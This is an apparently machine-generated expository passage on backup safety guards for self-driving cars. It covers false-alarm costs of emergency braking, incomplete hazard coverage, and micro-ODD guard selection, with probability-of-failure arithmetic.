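Automatic emergency braking is the obvious backup guard for a car, and the United States will require it on new cars and light trucks by September 2029. Bloomfield and Rushby think strong assurance is feasible for a narrow task, such as preventing forward collisions on highways at less than 80 miles per hour. But the system may brake when there is no danger, or brake hard when slowing a little earlier would have been enough. It can also cause a rear-end collision.

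These side effects can outweigh the benefit. In the three-layer example, the guard faces a real demand once in 10,000 hours. Suppose it also brakes needlessly once in 1,000 hours, and one needless stop in 10,000 causes a crash. Ten out of eleven interventions are then needless, and they cause crashes at a rate of

10⁻³ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁷ per hour

This is ten times the rate at which the whole system fails to handle hazards. A guard with a pfd of 10⁻⁴ therefore also needs a limit on false alarms, as a reactor's protection system does.

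Comparing diverse perception systems can cause unnecessary stops. *The Safety Shell* (2023) describes a design that switches to a fallback when two perception systems disagree. The design's main drawback is that many insignificant differences can trigger the switch and stop the car. According to *Safety integrity framework for automated driving*, BMW's Personal Pilot L3 switches to a safe fallback path only when the car violates two or more safety limits, each calculated from a different sensor channel. This prevents one sensor's false detection from triggering the switch, but it also means the car does not switch when only one sensor detects a real obstacle.

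Incomplete coverage is a more basic problem. If the guard cannot recognize 1% of the hazards that reach it, its pfd is at least 10⁻², however well it handles the rest, and the three-layer system's failure rate rises from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁶ per hour. Bloomfield and Rushby cite tests in which current emergency braking was somewhat effective against rear-end collisions but useless against sideways collisions at intersections, and a study that sorted 5.9 million accidents involving human drivers into 37 categories.

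A guard against collisions needs few responses, even if accidents have many causes, because at the last second a car can only brake or swerve. But those responses don't help if the guard fails to detect the hazard, and stopping can itself be hazardous. San Francisco has reported dozens of incidents in which driverless taxis got in the way of emergency crews.

The learned driver also has to allow for the guard. It might have to choose a worse manoeuvre because a safe one would trigger the emergency brakes.

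### Guards for narrower conditions

Developers can make the guard's task easier by limiting where a self-driving car operates, for example to motorways. Fewer kinds of hazard can then arise, so a simple guard is more likely to cover them. The permitted conditions form the car's operational design domain. The car must hand over control or stop when it leaves this domain, so it has to recognize reliably when it is leaving.

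Bloomfield and Rushby propose dividing the conditions more finely into "micro-ODDs", each with its own backup guard. In dense traffic, the guard might use forward-looking radar and emergency braking. On an open highway, it might use cameras and conventional image processing to look further ahead, and only reduce speed. Each guard could then intervene more gently and cause fewer false alarms than a single guard for all conditions.

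A detector has to select the right guard, and its errors add to the guard's own. If it selects the wrong one on one demand in a thousand, and the wrong guard always fails, the pfd rises from 10⁻⁴ to

0.999 × 10⁻⁴ + 10⁻³ ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻³

Bloomfield and Rushby expect the detector's task to be simple enough for conventional software, or for a learned component that developers can credibly show to be trustworthy. A learned detector looks doubtful if the guards need a pfd of 10⁻⁴. To add no more than a tenth to that figure, the detector could be wrong on at most one demand in 100,000, which is stricter than tests of learned components can usually support. Conventional positioning and a map could be used to determine whether the car is on a highway, much as the drone's guard checks whether the drone is inside its airspace, but the detector would need sensors to determine whether the traffic ahead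 has stopped.
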